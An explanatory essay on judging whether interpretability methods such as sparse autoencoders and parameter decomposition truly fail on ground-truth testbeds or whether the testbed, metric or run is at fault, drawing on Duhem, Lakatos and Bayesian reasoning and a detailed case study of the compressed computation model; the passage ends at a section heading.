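# Telling Testbed Artifacts from Genuine Method Failures in Interpretability Evaluation

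## What ground-truth testbeds are and why failing one can be ambiguous

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but produces no explanation of them. Researchers have built many methods that inspect a trained network and describe how it works. To check whether a method's descriptions are correct, they can run it on a *ground-truth testbed*, which is a model or dataset built so that they know in advance what the method should find.

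A method can fail on a testbed because the method does not work or because something is wrong with the experiment. The testbed may lack the structure its builders think it has, or it may differ from real networks in a way that makes a good method fail. The score may measure the wrong thing, or somebody may have run the method badly. Researchers need to know the cause to decide whether to look for another method or fix the experiment.

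### What the methods claim to deliver

Some methods are meant to trace an output back to parts of the input. For an image classifier, such an *attribution* is usually a heat map over the pixels, where brightness is supposed to show which pixels the prediction depended on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes attribution from mechanistic interpretability, the search inside the network for the computation that links input to output. Mechanistic methods are mostly meant to find features or circuits.

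A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. At each layer, the network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much of the field assumes that a feature is a direction in this space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and adding the arrow for "woman" gives an arrow close to the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

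A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a network may need to represent far more features than that. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and the network can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise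 from their toy networks to large models, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

If features overlap, reading off single neurons will not reveal them, and this is the problem that dictionary learning tries to solve: from activations alone, learn a long list of directions such that a few of them add up to any given activation. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Each learned unit, or *latent*, has a direction and a rule for when it is active. On the word "Paris", for instance, an SAE might switch on one latent for capital cities and another for France, and leave thousands off. The standard training loss is

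‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, ĥ the SAE's reconstruction of it, ‖z‖₁ the summed strength of the active latents, and λ a setting for how heavily to penalise that sum. The true features appear nowhere in this formula. The hope is that the cheapest accurate description of the activations will turn out to be the one the network uses.

A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. One well-studied circuit lets a language model continue a repeated sequence. If B was followed by C earlier in the text, the model predicts C when B appears again. The circuit uses two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One copies information about each word to the next position, and the other uses that information to find the word that followed B earlier.

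Researchers commonly test claims about components with an *interchange intervention*. They run the model on one input (the base), replace an internal activation with its value from a run on another input (the source), and observe the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the replaced activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines the operation and makes it central to a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a network.

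### Why ordinary models cannot settle the matter

Nobody knows the true features of a working language model, so nobody can check the features an SAE finds against them. Circuits pose the same problem. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a procedure for checking circuits must itself be tested on whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, and the true circuits of the interesting models are unknown.

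Without ground truth, people judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, which is a very weak test. A popular way to label a direction is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues report that this often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also describe a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

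Heat maps have the same problem. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of every image, so the stamp predicts cancer very well. If the heat map highlights the lungs and not the corner, either the network learned medically relevant signs and the map is right, or the network relies on the stamp and the map is wrong. Agreement with a radiologist can't settle which, because a network can reach the same diagnosis using different evidence.

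### How the truth gets into a testbed

The most direct approach is to write the weights instead of training them. In a *compiled model*, a program has translated a known algorithm into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The standard compiler is Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). Researchers can also set the weights by hand. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built an image network that counts the pixels of each of several colours and names the most common one, so they know that every pixel of a counted colour matters equally. Writing the weights makes the ground truth as certain as it can be, but the resulting network may not resemble a trained one.

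Another approach trains the network but steers it towards a chosen circuit. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes interchange intervention training, in which researchers decide beforehand which parts of the network should play which role in the circuit. During training they perform the same interchange intervention on the circuit and on the network, and penalise the network whenever the two outputs differ. Components with no assigned role can still influence the output, so the InterpBench models come from a stricter version that penalises this influence as well. With this approach, the circuit is a reliable ground truth only to the extent that the penalties made the network follow it.

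For testing SAEs one can do without a network altogether. The experimenter picks a set of directions dᵢ, draws at random which of them are active in each sample and how strongly (cᵢ), and adds them up:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

with b a fixed offset. The SAE sees only the sums a and has to recover the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The directions are true by definition, and what stays open is whether real activations are built anything like this.

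Attribution methods need a different kind of testbed, in which only one part of the input can matter to the task. The simplest designs put the signal in one place and irrelevant material everywhere else. In *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), for example, the left half of each 64-by-64-pixel image carries the quantity to predict and the right half carries something unrelated. Zhou and colleagues go further by designing the task so that a model can succeed only by using the planted signal. They keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which caps the expected accuracy of any classifier relying only on the original content at the larger of r and 1 − r. Then they add a watermark or some other mark according to the resulting label. At r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a network that scores 95 per cent must be using the mark.

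*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of networks trained on pictures of dogs and cats, some of which carry the watermark. For one group, the watermark is on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures; for the other, it is on half of each. The watermark therefore helps only the first group tell dogs from cats, and a heat map that reflects what the networks learned should show that difference.

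### A poor score on an easy model

The following case is invented, but its parts are realistic. A researcher wants to test the claim that SAEs recover the directions a model uses. For an easy test, the researcher compiles a small program into a model that reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far were "x". Lindner and colleagues' running example is a similar program, whose compiled version has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one that records whether the current letter is an "x", and one for the running fraction. The researcher's model has the same layout. Each variable has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so there is no superposition to untangle.

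The researcher trains an SAE with 56 latents on activations taken after the model has computed the "is it an x" variable, and the SAE reconstructs them almost perfectly. The researcher then compares the SAE's learned directions with the known true directions using mean max cosine similarity, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also uses for SAEs on toy data. This metric takes each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction (1 for identical, 0 for perpendicular) and averages these values over the true directions. The result is 0.62, and the researcher concludes that SAEs fail even in the easiest case.

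An SAE can reconstruct activations well while matching the true directions poorly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE design explained 89 per cent of the variance in a set of synthetic activations, but its match to the true directions scored only 0.49. Another design scored 0.83 on the same data.

The SAE is an obvious possible cause of the failure. In this model, the letter "x" activates two directions, one for the input encoding and one for the variable that the program computes from it, and the two are always active together. Two separate latents, each at strength 1, add 2 to the sum that the loss penalises. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the pair just as well but adds only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged latent, even though the researcher wanted the SAE to recover the two directions separately.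 The merged latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either one.

But the testbed is suspect too. If two variables always vary together, no method that uses only activations could separate them. A model like this also has a constant input dimension that is always on, whereas SAEs are meant for features that are mostly off. The compiler may also have reserved directions for values that never occur, which Lindner and colleagues acknowledge can happen with theirs, and no method can recover a direction that no input activates. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their comparison because models that perform a single task have too few features to show superposition.

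The score can also make a failure ambiguous. An SAE can reasonably store the constant in its bias, a fixed offset that it adds to every reconstruction, but the score covers only latents and so counts the constant as missed. It is also unclear how bad 0.62 is, because 56 random directions in 14 dimensions would score about 0.58. The range from useless to perfect is therefore narrower than it looks. Scores for methods other than SAEs can mislead too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found in language models. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that did better on the usual score reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

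Finally, the researcher may have run the method incorrectly. They may have chosen λ badly, stopped training too early, or accidentally taken activations from a layer where the program had not yet computed the variable in question. The result of 0.62 is compatible with any of these explanations, or several at once.

### Artifact, genuine failure, or some of each

The *method claim* is the statement under test, here that SAEs recover the directions a model uses. An *auxiliary assumption* is anything else that must hold for us to expect the method to pass: that the listed directions are active, that the score rewards a correct answer, and that the training run worked properly. A *testbed artifact* is a failure caused by a property of the testbed or the task rather than a defect in the method. A *genuine method failure* is a failure that remains after the auxiliary assumptions have been checked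 and found to hold. A failure caused by a broken score or a faulty training run is neither, so it can't be used to judge the method or the testbed.

How to interpret a failure depends largely on the method's *intended regime*, the conditions under which it is designed to work. For SAEs, these are sparse features stored as directions, usually with more features than dimensions. If an SAE fails on an invented model, a defender can fairly object that the model lies outside this regime. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed their benchmark to rule out this objection. Its features are sparse, overlapping directions by construction, and they argue that an SAE that fails under such favourable conditions has little hope on a real language model. A defender who raises the objection must also give up the unqualified claim that SAEs recover the directions a model uses and replace it with a narrower one.

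A failure often comes partly from the testbed and partly from the method. Suppose the researcher rewrites the program so that the two "x" variables sometimes disagree, checks that everything else is in order, and trains the SAE again. If the score rises to 0.97, the original failure was mostly an artifact. If it stays near 0.62, the merged pair was not the cause. If it rises only to 0.80, the testbed caused part of the shortfall, and the SAE is still blending or missing directions that the data would now allow it to find.

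## Listing what a verdict of failure assumes

To predict that an SAE would score well on the compiled model, the researcher in the invented example needed auxiliary assumptions as well as the method claim. Written out, the reasoning behind a verdict of failure is:

- If the method claim and every auxiliary assumption are true, the method passes.
- The method did not pass.
- So the method claim or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

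To get from there to "the method does not work", the researcher has to show that the auxiliary assumptions were true.

### The Duhem-Quine problem

Philosophers of science have discussed this difficulty for over a century. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described it in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. He concluded that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

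One of Duhem's examples concerns the nature of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory, and some physicists concluded that the particle theory was false. Duhem thought the result refuted only the system as a whole from which Newton and his followers had derived the speeds, and that physicists could have kept the particles and changed some other assumption, such as how water acts on them.

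Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. A researcher who blames the testbed for a bad score could be in either position, and can't tell which from the score alone.

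Duhem thought the problem affected only theoretical physics. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all beliefs. Suppose you expect brick houses on Elm Street and see none. You could conclude that the houses are not brick, that you are on the wrong street, that you are mistaken about what brick looks like, or even that you are hallucinating. Quine considered some of these conclusions more sensible than others, and thought that people prefer the one that disturbs their other beliefs least. But he held that anyone can keep any belief by changing enough others.

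In Quine's version, a defender of SAEs could blame every bad score on faulty computer arithmetic. That is logically possible but doesn't help anyone running a test. A tester needs a short list of assumptions that do go wrong in practice, with a way to check each one.

### When it is reasonable to defend a method

If a failed test never forces anyone to give up a claim, there has to be some way to tell a reasonable defence from stubbornness. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he described science as a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, scientists change the belt and keep the core.

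Karl Popper, whose views Lakatos was revising, thought it unscientific to rescue a refuted theory with an improvised assumption. Lakatos thought this would condemn too much good science. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year. Nobody saw such a shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus, but those who kept the theory were right. The shift was too small for the available telescopes, and astronomers first detected it in 1838.

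Lakatos called a series of theories *progressive* if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and some of those predictions come true. If the changes only explain away failures, the series is *degenerating* and the changes are ad hoc in the bad sense. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly see resistance to refutation as a flaw in human reasoning, but the Neptune case shows it can also lead to discoveries.

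If a defender of SAEs answers the score of 0.62 by saying that compiled models are too artificial, that would excuse any bad score on any compiled model, and it predicts nothing about the next experiment. If the defender instead says that the SAE merged the two "x" variables because they are always active together, then the SAE should contain a latent pointing halfway between the two directions, and it should learn separate latents once the variables are sometimes active separately. Both predictions could turn out false, so this defence is testable. One bad defence does not discredit a method, since Lakatos judged a whole series of theories and allowed that a degenerating series could recover. But a defender who needs a new excuse for each testbed has a weak case.

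### Five assumptions to check

The auxiliary assumptions behind a testbed failure mostly fall under five headings:

1. The testbed really has the structure its builders say it has.
2. The testbed lies in the method's intended regime.
3. The researchers ran the method competently.
4. The test can tell a working method from a broken one.
5. The metric measures the property that the method claim is about.

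Researchers have to check whether the testbed has its stated structure without using the method under test. In a compiled model, they can record activations over many inputs and see whether any listed direction is never active. In a trained testbed, they can perform an interchange intervention on the component that supposedly carries a variable. If the output does not change as the known circuit implies, the model is not using that circuit. For a dataset with a planted signal, they can remove the signal and train a new network. If the new network still predicts the labels well, the signal was not the only way to predict them.

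One can check whether a testbed lies in the intended regime only if somebody has stated that regime in measurable terms. For SAEs, one can measure how often each feature is active and how many features there are per dimension. A constant input dimension clearly violates the sparsity condition. But a violation may be harmless, so anyone defending the method also needs evidence that it caused the failure. The best evidence is that the method passes after one changes only that condition.

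A method can still be at fault when it is used outside its regime. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) examined inferring relations between words from attention weights, the numbers that set how much each position in a text draws on the others. If the position of "Labradoodle" draws heavily on the position of "dog", a researcher might conclude that the model has linked the breed to the species. That conclusion assumes the activations at each position still represent the word that started there. By the middle layers, the activations had lost much of their similarity to the original word's representation and become mixtures of several positions.

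That is a good reason for doubt, though not a proof, because activations can change direction and still carry information about a word. More importantly, these were ordinary language models, the kind people use the method on. If they don't meet a condition the method needs, that is a defect of the method, although the same problem in a toy model can excuse it.

If longer training, other settings or the developers' own code substantially raises a method's score, the original low score came from incompetent use. Abdelhalim and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation for their own negative results by copying the preprocessing and settings of earlier studies and choosing the regression model size that gave the lowest error on held-out data. Copying standard practice shows that a run was typical, but success with the same code on a case where the method is known to work would be stronger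 evidence that the run was competent.

Whether a test can separate working methods from broken ones depends on the whole experiment. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would very probably not have passed it. A verdict of failure requires instead that a working method would very probably have passed. The search for stellar parallax before 1838 did not meet this condition, because a correct theory was bound to fail it.

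A test can also be too lenient. The standard check is a *negative control*, something that should fail the test. Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the word representations, added noise to the attention computation and swapped positions, and the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible. A test that accepts attention maps because they look sensible would therefore accept broken ones too.

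The check on the metric is an *oracle control*, which tests whether the known correct answer gets a high score. Abdelhalim and colleagues ran a similar check. They trained regressions to predict, from the language model BERT's representation of a word, the properties that a psychological dataset lists for the thing the word names. On a dataset with 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, the score was 0.25. When they gave the regression the property lists themselves as input, it scored only 0.27, so 0.25 was almost as good as this set-up allows, even though it looks like a plain failure on a scale that ends at 1.

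Abdelhalim and colleagues also tested whether a score near the ceiling means that the representations contain the properties. Shuffling the properties lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.10, and replacing them with random noise lowered it to 0.01. They describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals and conclude that the structure of the dataset drives the results. This is too strong, because 0.10 is less than half of 0.25. The scores are closer as shares of their ceilings, at 77 per cent for the shuffled data and 93 per cent for the original, because the shuffled data had a lower ceiling of 0.13. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that a good part of the score has nothing to do with meaning, and nobody could interpret 0.25 without the controls.

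### How a failure divides the blame

Duhem's argument establishes only that something in the group is false. With probabilities, we can also calculate how much a failure should lower confidence in each part, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

These numbers are illustrative. Before the test, a researcher gives the method claim a probability of 0.6. Independently, the auxiliary assumptions all hold with probability 0.7. The method's chance of passing is 0.9 if the claim is true and all the auxiliaries hold, 0.3 if the claim is true but at least one auxiliary fails, and 0.2 if the claim is false.

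Suppose the method fails. If the claim is true, the chance of a failure was

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28

and if the claim is false, it was 0.8. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the claim after the failure is

(0.6 × 0.28) / (0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.168 / 0.488 ≈ 0.34

Confidence in the method has dropped from 0.6 to 0.34. How far it drops depends heavily on the auxiliaries:

| Probability that the auxiliaries hold | Chance of failure if the claim is true | Probability of the claim after a failure |
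|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

A failure is weak evidence against a method if nobody has checked the testbed, because even good methods often fail on unchecked testbeds. Failure on a well-checked testbed is stronger evidence, since good methods rarely fail there, but researchers can easily overestimate how well a testbed has been checked. If the five assumptions on the list are independent and a researcher is 93 per cent sure of each, the probability that all five hold is only about 0.7. The researcher would have to be 99 per cent sure of each to raise that probability to 0.95.

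The researcher can also check the auxiliaries after the failure. Starting from the 0.7 case, if they find that every auxiliary held, the probability of the claim falls further, to about 0.16. If the auxiliaries did not hold, it rises back to 0.57, close to the original 0.6. So the same bad score can be serious evidence against the method or almost none, depending on whether the auxiliaries held in the testbed, which the researcher can find out.

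The 0.2 chance that a broken method passes also matters. If it were 0.6, the failure would leave the probability of the claim at about 0.51. When broken methods pass a test easily, failing it is weaker evidence that a method is broken.

In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, the philosopher Jon Dorling (1982) applies this kind of calculation to a historical case. The Moon's motion appeared to be speeding up over the centuries, and Laplace seemed to have derived the effect from Newton's theory. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter. Dorling argues that this was rational. He gives Newton's theory an initial probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary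 assumption 0.6. After the failed prediction, these fall to 0.897 and about 0.003.

Dorling gives Newton's theory a lower starting probability than the auxiliary, 0.6 against 0.9, yet the theory falls only to 0.56 while the auxiliary drops to 0.067. The asymmetry comes mainly from the rival theories. Dorling assumes that only about 2 per cent of the probability belonging to Newton's rivals went to theories that could explain the Moon's acceleration. Switching theories would therefore hardly have helped to explain it, so the failure counted mostly against the auxiliary.

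Interpretability methods do not have this protection. The rival hypothesis, that the method does not work, explains a failed test very well, giving it a probability of 0.8 in the illustrative example. A testbed failure is therefore closer to the cases Dorling contrasts with the Moon, in which a plausible alternative readily predicts the anomalous result and the original theory loses much of its credibility. Defenders of a method who cite Newton as a precedent for blaming the auxiliaries leave out that this was reasonable in his case because no plausible rival predicted the result.

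Michael Strevens proposed a simpler Bayesian calculation in 2001 that uses only the fact that the claim and the auxiliaries are not all true. With the auxiliaries at 0.95, it would give the claim a probability of 0.07 instead of 0.20, mostly because it leaves out the possibility that a working method fails a sound test by bad luck. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that the simplification is much stronger than it looks. The objection seems right for testbeds, where results vary from one training run to the next.

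Mayo rejects the whole approach. She calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem, because one can always find starting probabilities that give the desired verdict. Swapping the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary would shift the blame to the theory. In her view, scientists who want to blame an auxiliary must produce positive evidence against it, from a test that doesn't depend on how much they believe the main hypothesis. A doctor can test for strep throat without calculating the probability of every other illness that might explain the symptoms. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesianism as a methodology of science, also doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

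Mayo is right that the calculation cannot show what went wrong. A fan of SAEs and a sceptic could each choose numbers that suit their view without learning anything about the compiled model. But the calculation does show how much there is to gain from a check, and Mayo's approach supplies the standard for that check. By that standard, somebody has to look for the merged latent before blaming the merged variables for the score of 0.62.

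### Claims that a test could refute

All this assumes that the claim about a method is definite enough to predict a pass or a failure, and many interpretability claims are not. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that such claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable, in their sense, if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. They draw on Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who objected that attention heat maps and similar pictures often help researchers build intuitions without committing them to anything testable.

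Lee and colleagues think claims based on interventions are an improvement, but many are still inadequate. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, and the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the real cause.

They illustrate a related problem with a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data could show which. The compiled model in the invented example has the same problem with its two "x" variables. A claim about what such a neuron represents can be tested only on inputs that have one property without the other.

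Mechanistic Validity's online *Case Study* assesses SAE features against a long list of validity criteria and rates the features' falsifiability as "Unclear". Testing the claim that a latent represents deception by checking whether it is active on deceptive text would be circular, because researchers chose the label by looking at the text that activates the latent. The assessment suggests conditions that could count against the claim. One is that artificially strengthening the latent does not make the model's outputs more deceptive. Another concerns whether an SAE trained from a different random seed finds a matching feature. The assessment criticizes most papers for stating no such conditions.

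These conditions are an improvement, but they come with auxiliary assumptions of their own. According to the same assessment, strengthening a typical strong feature to about five times its normal activation produces clear effects, while ten times or more produces repetitive or incoherent text. So if the "deception" latent has no effect, the label may be wrong or the researcher may have used the wrong strength. A defender of the label can always blame the strength unless the researcher decides beforehand which strengths to try and confirms that they work on a feature with a known effect.

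## Checking that the testbed contains the structure it is said to contain

Researchers who train a network on a task they designed know the task, but they may be wrong about how the network solves it. The clearest published example is a small network built to test a method called parameter decomposition.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

A network can store features in superposition without computing in superposition. *Computation in superposition* means computing more non-linear functions than the network has neurons, by sharing neurons among functions that are rarely needed at the same time. If large models do this, interpretability methods have to separate computations that share neurons, and testing whether a method can do so requires a network known to contain such computations.

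Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a candidate testbed network. It takes 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1 and usually zero. It should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every input xᵢ, where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has only 50 neurons, each of which computes one ReLU.

Every input has its own fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, the residual stream. The network sums the directions of the active inputs. The neurons read from this sum and add their results to it, and the network reads each output along the direction of the matching input. The stream is supposed to carry x through to the output, and the neurons are supposed to compute ReLU(x).

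The naive solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the rest. When an ignored input is active, the mean squared error is ½∫₀¹x²dx, or about 0.167. Half the functions have this error and the other half have none, so the average is 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to be computing all 100 functions, though imperfectly.

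Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. They couldn't settle the question, so they called the phenomenon *compressed computation* instead.

### What parameter decomposition found

An SAE splits up a network's activations, whereas *parameter decomposition* splits up its weights. If θ is the list of all the weights, the method looks for components that add up to it,

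θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

such that each component is simple and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the version that Braun and colleagues introduced, an algorithm estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the most influential ones, and trains them to reproduce the output without the others.

APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and these components used the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then removed half the components at random. The error rose sharply if the component for the active input was among those removed, and the output barely changed otherwise. Some components also carried part of a second function.

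*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. For every input, SPD predicts how far each piece can shrink without changing the output. It tests these predictions during training by shrinking pieces at random.

APD and SPD both split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 parts, one per input. APD also split the outgoing weights into about 100 components, but SPD returned what looked like a single block that the network uses for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's result for the outgoing weights was wrong because of a badly chosen setting for the number of components to keep.

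No known ground truth supported that verdict. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were at first unsure which of the two answers was right, and that SPD's own output was the main thing that persuaded them. They also note that SPD's components matched the network's weights more closely and that its result better fitted a theory of computation in superposition. The closer match is a fair reason to prefer SPD, although a method can reproduce the weights accurately and still split them in the wrong places. The fit with the theory supports SPD's answer only if the network computes in superposition.

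### A term nobody meant to put in the labels

It probably does not, according to Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had helped build the original model. Their argument starts with the residual stream. If W is the matrix whose columns are the 100 random directions, the network's output is

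ŷ = WᵀWx + (what the neurons add)

If the directions were exactly perpendicular, WᵀW would be the identity matrix I and x would arrive unchanged. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular. Two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in one direction or the other, so each active input leaks slightly into the other 99 outputs. Bhagat and colleagues write WᵀW as I − M and call M the mixing matrix. The target is x + ReLU(x) and the stream delivers x − Mx, so the neurons have to supply

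ReLU(x) + Mx

Suppose only the first input is active, with value 1, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the second input's direction. The stream puts 0.03 on the second output, where the target is 0, and the neurons can reduce the error by adding −0.03. The network could therefore lower its loss by using its neurons to correct such errors, without computing any more ReLUs.

To find out which task the advantage came from, Bhagat and colleagues trained networks of 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M:

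- With M as in the original model, they reproduced the original results. A random symmetric matrix gave almost exactly the same losses.
- With M = 0, which is the task the builders had in mind, the networks did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs.
- As they increased the size of M's entries from zero, the loss fell steadily until their standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose again. Networks that were computing 100 ReLUs in superposition should not have needed a larger nuisance term to do well.

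The noise might still have helped only by guiding training to a good solution. According to the original 2025 post of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual stream helped in this way but was not the source of the lower loss. Bhagat and colleagues therefore trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training it on clean labels. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above, which rules this explanation out.

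The messier task gives a lower loss, plausibly because a moderate M makes some input directions matter more than others. Since ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, the linear part of the labels is (½I + M)x. If M is zero, every direction matters equally, and 50 neurons can cover only half of them. With a moderate M, 50 neurons that cover the more important directions leave less error. This fits the weights Bhagat and colleagues observed, where the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions that M strengthens.

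They did not fully explain the network. Weights they derived from M alone also beat the naive loss, but by less than the trained network did, and looked different from the trained weights. They also compared the noisy networks with the naive loss for clean labels, and did not calculate the naive loss for noisy labels. Neither gap affects the most important result, the one at M = 0.

The 2025 post also explains the observation that made Braun and colleagues hesitate. They had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. When evaluated over a range of sparsities, the networks trained on sparse inputs do well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones. Braun and colleagues were right to doubt that the model computed in superposition, but the evidence that led them to doubt it was a result of how they had evaluated the networks.

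### What happens to the earlier passes and failures

APD and SPD both passed a test on this network. The components they found matched the network's weights, and removing those components had the expected effects. But these results do not show that either method can separate computations in superposition, because the network probably contains none.

Even the agreement on 100 input components is weaker evidence than it looks. The 100 input directions are linearly independent, so anyone can split the weights leading into the neurons exactly into 100 parts, one per input, whatever the network has learned. The methods still had to find that split, but we can learn little about the network's mechanism from the fact that the split exists.

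A failure would have been just as hard to interpret. If a method had returned 50 components that lined up with the mixing matrix, a tester in early 2025 would have marked it wrong for missing half the functions, even though those components might have described the network better than the expected answer did.

In the online discussion of SPD, a reader cited Bhagat and colleagues' result against the method, arguing that SPD had revealed nothing about the weights leading out of the neurons and that the network lacked the property SPD was designed for. The reader added that fixed embedding directions made the network unlike a real one, which can learn how its features interfere. One of SPD's developers agreed that the model was a worse testbed than they had hoped, but defended the single output block. The developer argued that reading out each result separately would be very noisy, so a network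 that computes in superposition should often use one linear map for everything. The prediction is reasonable, but the compressed computation model could not be used to test it.

Other toy results are unaffected. In the model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, the expected components are the columns of the weight matrix. APD recovered their directions with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 but made them about 10 per cent too short at worst. SPD got both direction and length nearly right. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix in the middle of that model, APD failed and SPD succeeded. However, these models only test whether a method can handle stored features, not shared computation.

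Braun and colleagues also hand-coded a network in which separate neurons compute four trigonometric functions, so the ground truth was known. APD mostly separated the functions, but small changes in its settings caused large divergences, and the run shown is one that Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked. They suggest that APD may have struggled because the network was hand-coded rather than trained. That would make the instability a testbed artifact, but APD was also sensitive to its settings on trained models, so this explanation needs separate evidence.

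*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) offers a stronger case for a genuine method failure. It includes a toy model designed to have redundant mechanisms, and parameter decomposition missed many of them. The paper attributes this to the training loss, which favors using as few components as possible and so pushes the method to drop one of two mechanisms that do the same job. That reason applies beyond the toy model.

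On real language models, testers can check whether a decomposition reproduces the original model's behaviour, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats reproducing that behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for a decomposition to be correct.

### A version trained with a different loss

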